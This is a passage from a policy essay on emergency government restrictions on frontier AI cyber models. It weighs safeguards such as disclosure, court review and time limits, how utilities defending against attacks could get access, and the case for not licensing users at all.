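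Officials could also withdraw a certificate for reasons unrelated to how well the laboratory vets people. The three factories that BIS removed were on its list under the names of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) does not accuse them of breaking any condition. In its announcement, BIS called the program a "loophole" and said the companies would now be on a par with their competitors. It did not ask for public comment first, but it gave the factories four months' notice. A water utility could find another supplier in four months, but not in the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June.

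### An emergency power that runs out

Even good vetting would not be enough if a laboratory discovered after launch that its model was far more dangerous than it had thought. Someone would have to be able to stop access within hours, and a single official can do that faster than a committee.

The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. In return, it wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for restrictions imposed under any law. Other safeguards would address weaknesses that senators, auditors and researchers have found in existing arrangements.

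| Safeguard | What it could have changed in June 2026 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Commerce would have published its order and a summary of the reasons | Officials could keep the real reason secret |
| Court review | Anthropic or a customer could have had a judge test the evidence quickly | Judges tend to defer on national security |
| Legislative override | Congress could have voted to lift the controls | The president could veto the vote |
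| Published criteria with a classified annex | Officials would have had to name the test that Fable 5 failed | A vague public text could leave everything to the annex |
| Record of contacts with companies | Anthropic could have seen and answered what Amazon told officials | Officials could leave calls off the record |
| Independent appeal | A utility could have asked for an exemption | The reviewer could take longer than the emergency |

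A record of contacts would have a precedent. The Federal Communications Commission requires companies that lobby it privately on many pending decisions to file a public summary, usually within two business days.

How long the power lasts matters as much as the safeguards. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would never have taken effect. Under a seven-day limit, he would have had to justify the controls by June 19, before most of the harm to defenders occurred.

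A time limit does little if the official can extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has outlasted seven later administrations. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

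Congress let the main export control law lapse in 2001, and three presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers, renewed every year, until a new law passed in 2018. They kept renewing the emergency because that was easier than legislating, not because anyone thought it had lasted 17 years.

Requiring somebody else's approval is stricter. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. But during the Covid pandemic, ministers chose to use other laws with looser controls instead of that Act. An American official who found the conditions on a new emergency power too demanding could likewise go back to export controls, which is why the Center for American Progress wants its safeguards to apply to every law.

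A court could confirm the order instead of Congress, which may be in recess or unable to agree. American surveillance law already works this way in emergencies. The attorney general can authorize surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court has historically rejected very few applications. This may mean that judges approve almost anything, or that officials withdraw weak requests and fix the rest before a ruling. Either way, the official has to write down the reasons within a week, which Lutnick did not have to do for his restrictions on Anthropic.

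Restrictions can also outlive an emergency without a formal renewal. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that officials will repeatedly overreach on AI, retreat under criticism and leave a milder version "on the books". The June controls partly fit this prediction, because Anthropic kept consulting officials about who should get access after Commerce lifted the controls. Leicht thinks Congress should pass a modest law soon, because legislators who wait for a disaster often give the executive more power, as they did with the Patriot Act in 2001.

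### Defenders under attack

A combined system would fail if it made defenders wait during an attack. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw, so even a two-day review would be too slow for a utility that applied after noticing a break-in.

The delay depends on how the work is divided. If the utility needed OpenAI's approval, then a committee vote and then a minister's signature, it could wait for months. If each part handled different work, the engineer could begin immediately under a general license while the laboratory reviewed an application for the stronger model. Officials could check the utility against their intelligence during that review and would have to object by a fixed date. The minister would normally not be involved.

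Utilities should also get approval before they need access, as Validated End-Users do. A small utility might keep a stronger model switched off until an incident, which would save money and leave less access open to theft. OpenAI already leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it. It also normally accepts automated requests to its strongest cyber model only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key would be of little use elsewhere.

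A utility that had never applied for access could call one of OpenAI's approved security vendors, which can include companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its own security product and planned to add it to partners' tools. Relying on a security company would probably work for one utility with one break-in. If the same flaw hit 500 utilities on the same weekend, the security companies would have to choose whom to help first, and the smallest customers might wait longest.

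An emergency order that cuts off attackers' access to a model can also cut off defenders' access. Lawmakers could exempt organizations that had already passed vetting, unless the official explained why they too had to lose access. The exemption would be risky if the emergency was a break-in at one of those organizations, so the official would need the power to suspend that organization alone.

### No licensing of users at all

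Some opponents of AI restrictions would reject every combination and let everyone use the best models. Leicht describes this libertarian view, in which "abundant intelligence for all" is worth the danger. He doesn't adopt it, but he says he would tolerate considerably more misuse if it let more of the world benefit from frontier models.

Most people who ask for help with security have honest reasons, and any system for approving them gives officials or companies power over everyone else. There is therefore a serious case for punishing hackers without deciding in advance who may own the tools. The fourth section of Trump's order takes this approach, directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

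The history of encryption also supports this view. American officials restricted exports of strong encryption for much of the 1990s because criminals and foreign spies could use it. They dropped most of these restrictions around 2000, by which time online shopping and banking depended on the technology. Leicht accepts that governments failed to control encryption but thinks AI is easier to control because the best models need enormous data centers.

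A bigger difference is that encryption mainly protects its users, while an exploit can be used against people who never agreed to the risk. Prosecution is also a weak deterrent for attackers in Russia or North Korea, whom American police can rarely arrest. If a model gives attackers a large new advantage, releasing it to everyone at once removes the head start that early access gives defenders.

Even if the government abolished licensing, Anthropic could still restrict Mythos to customers it had chosen, and a utility it turned down would have no more rights than before. To remove user-level vetting completely, Congress would have to force laboratories to sell their most dangerous models to strangers, a much greater intrusion than a licensing rule.
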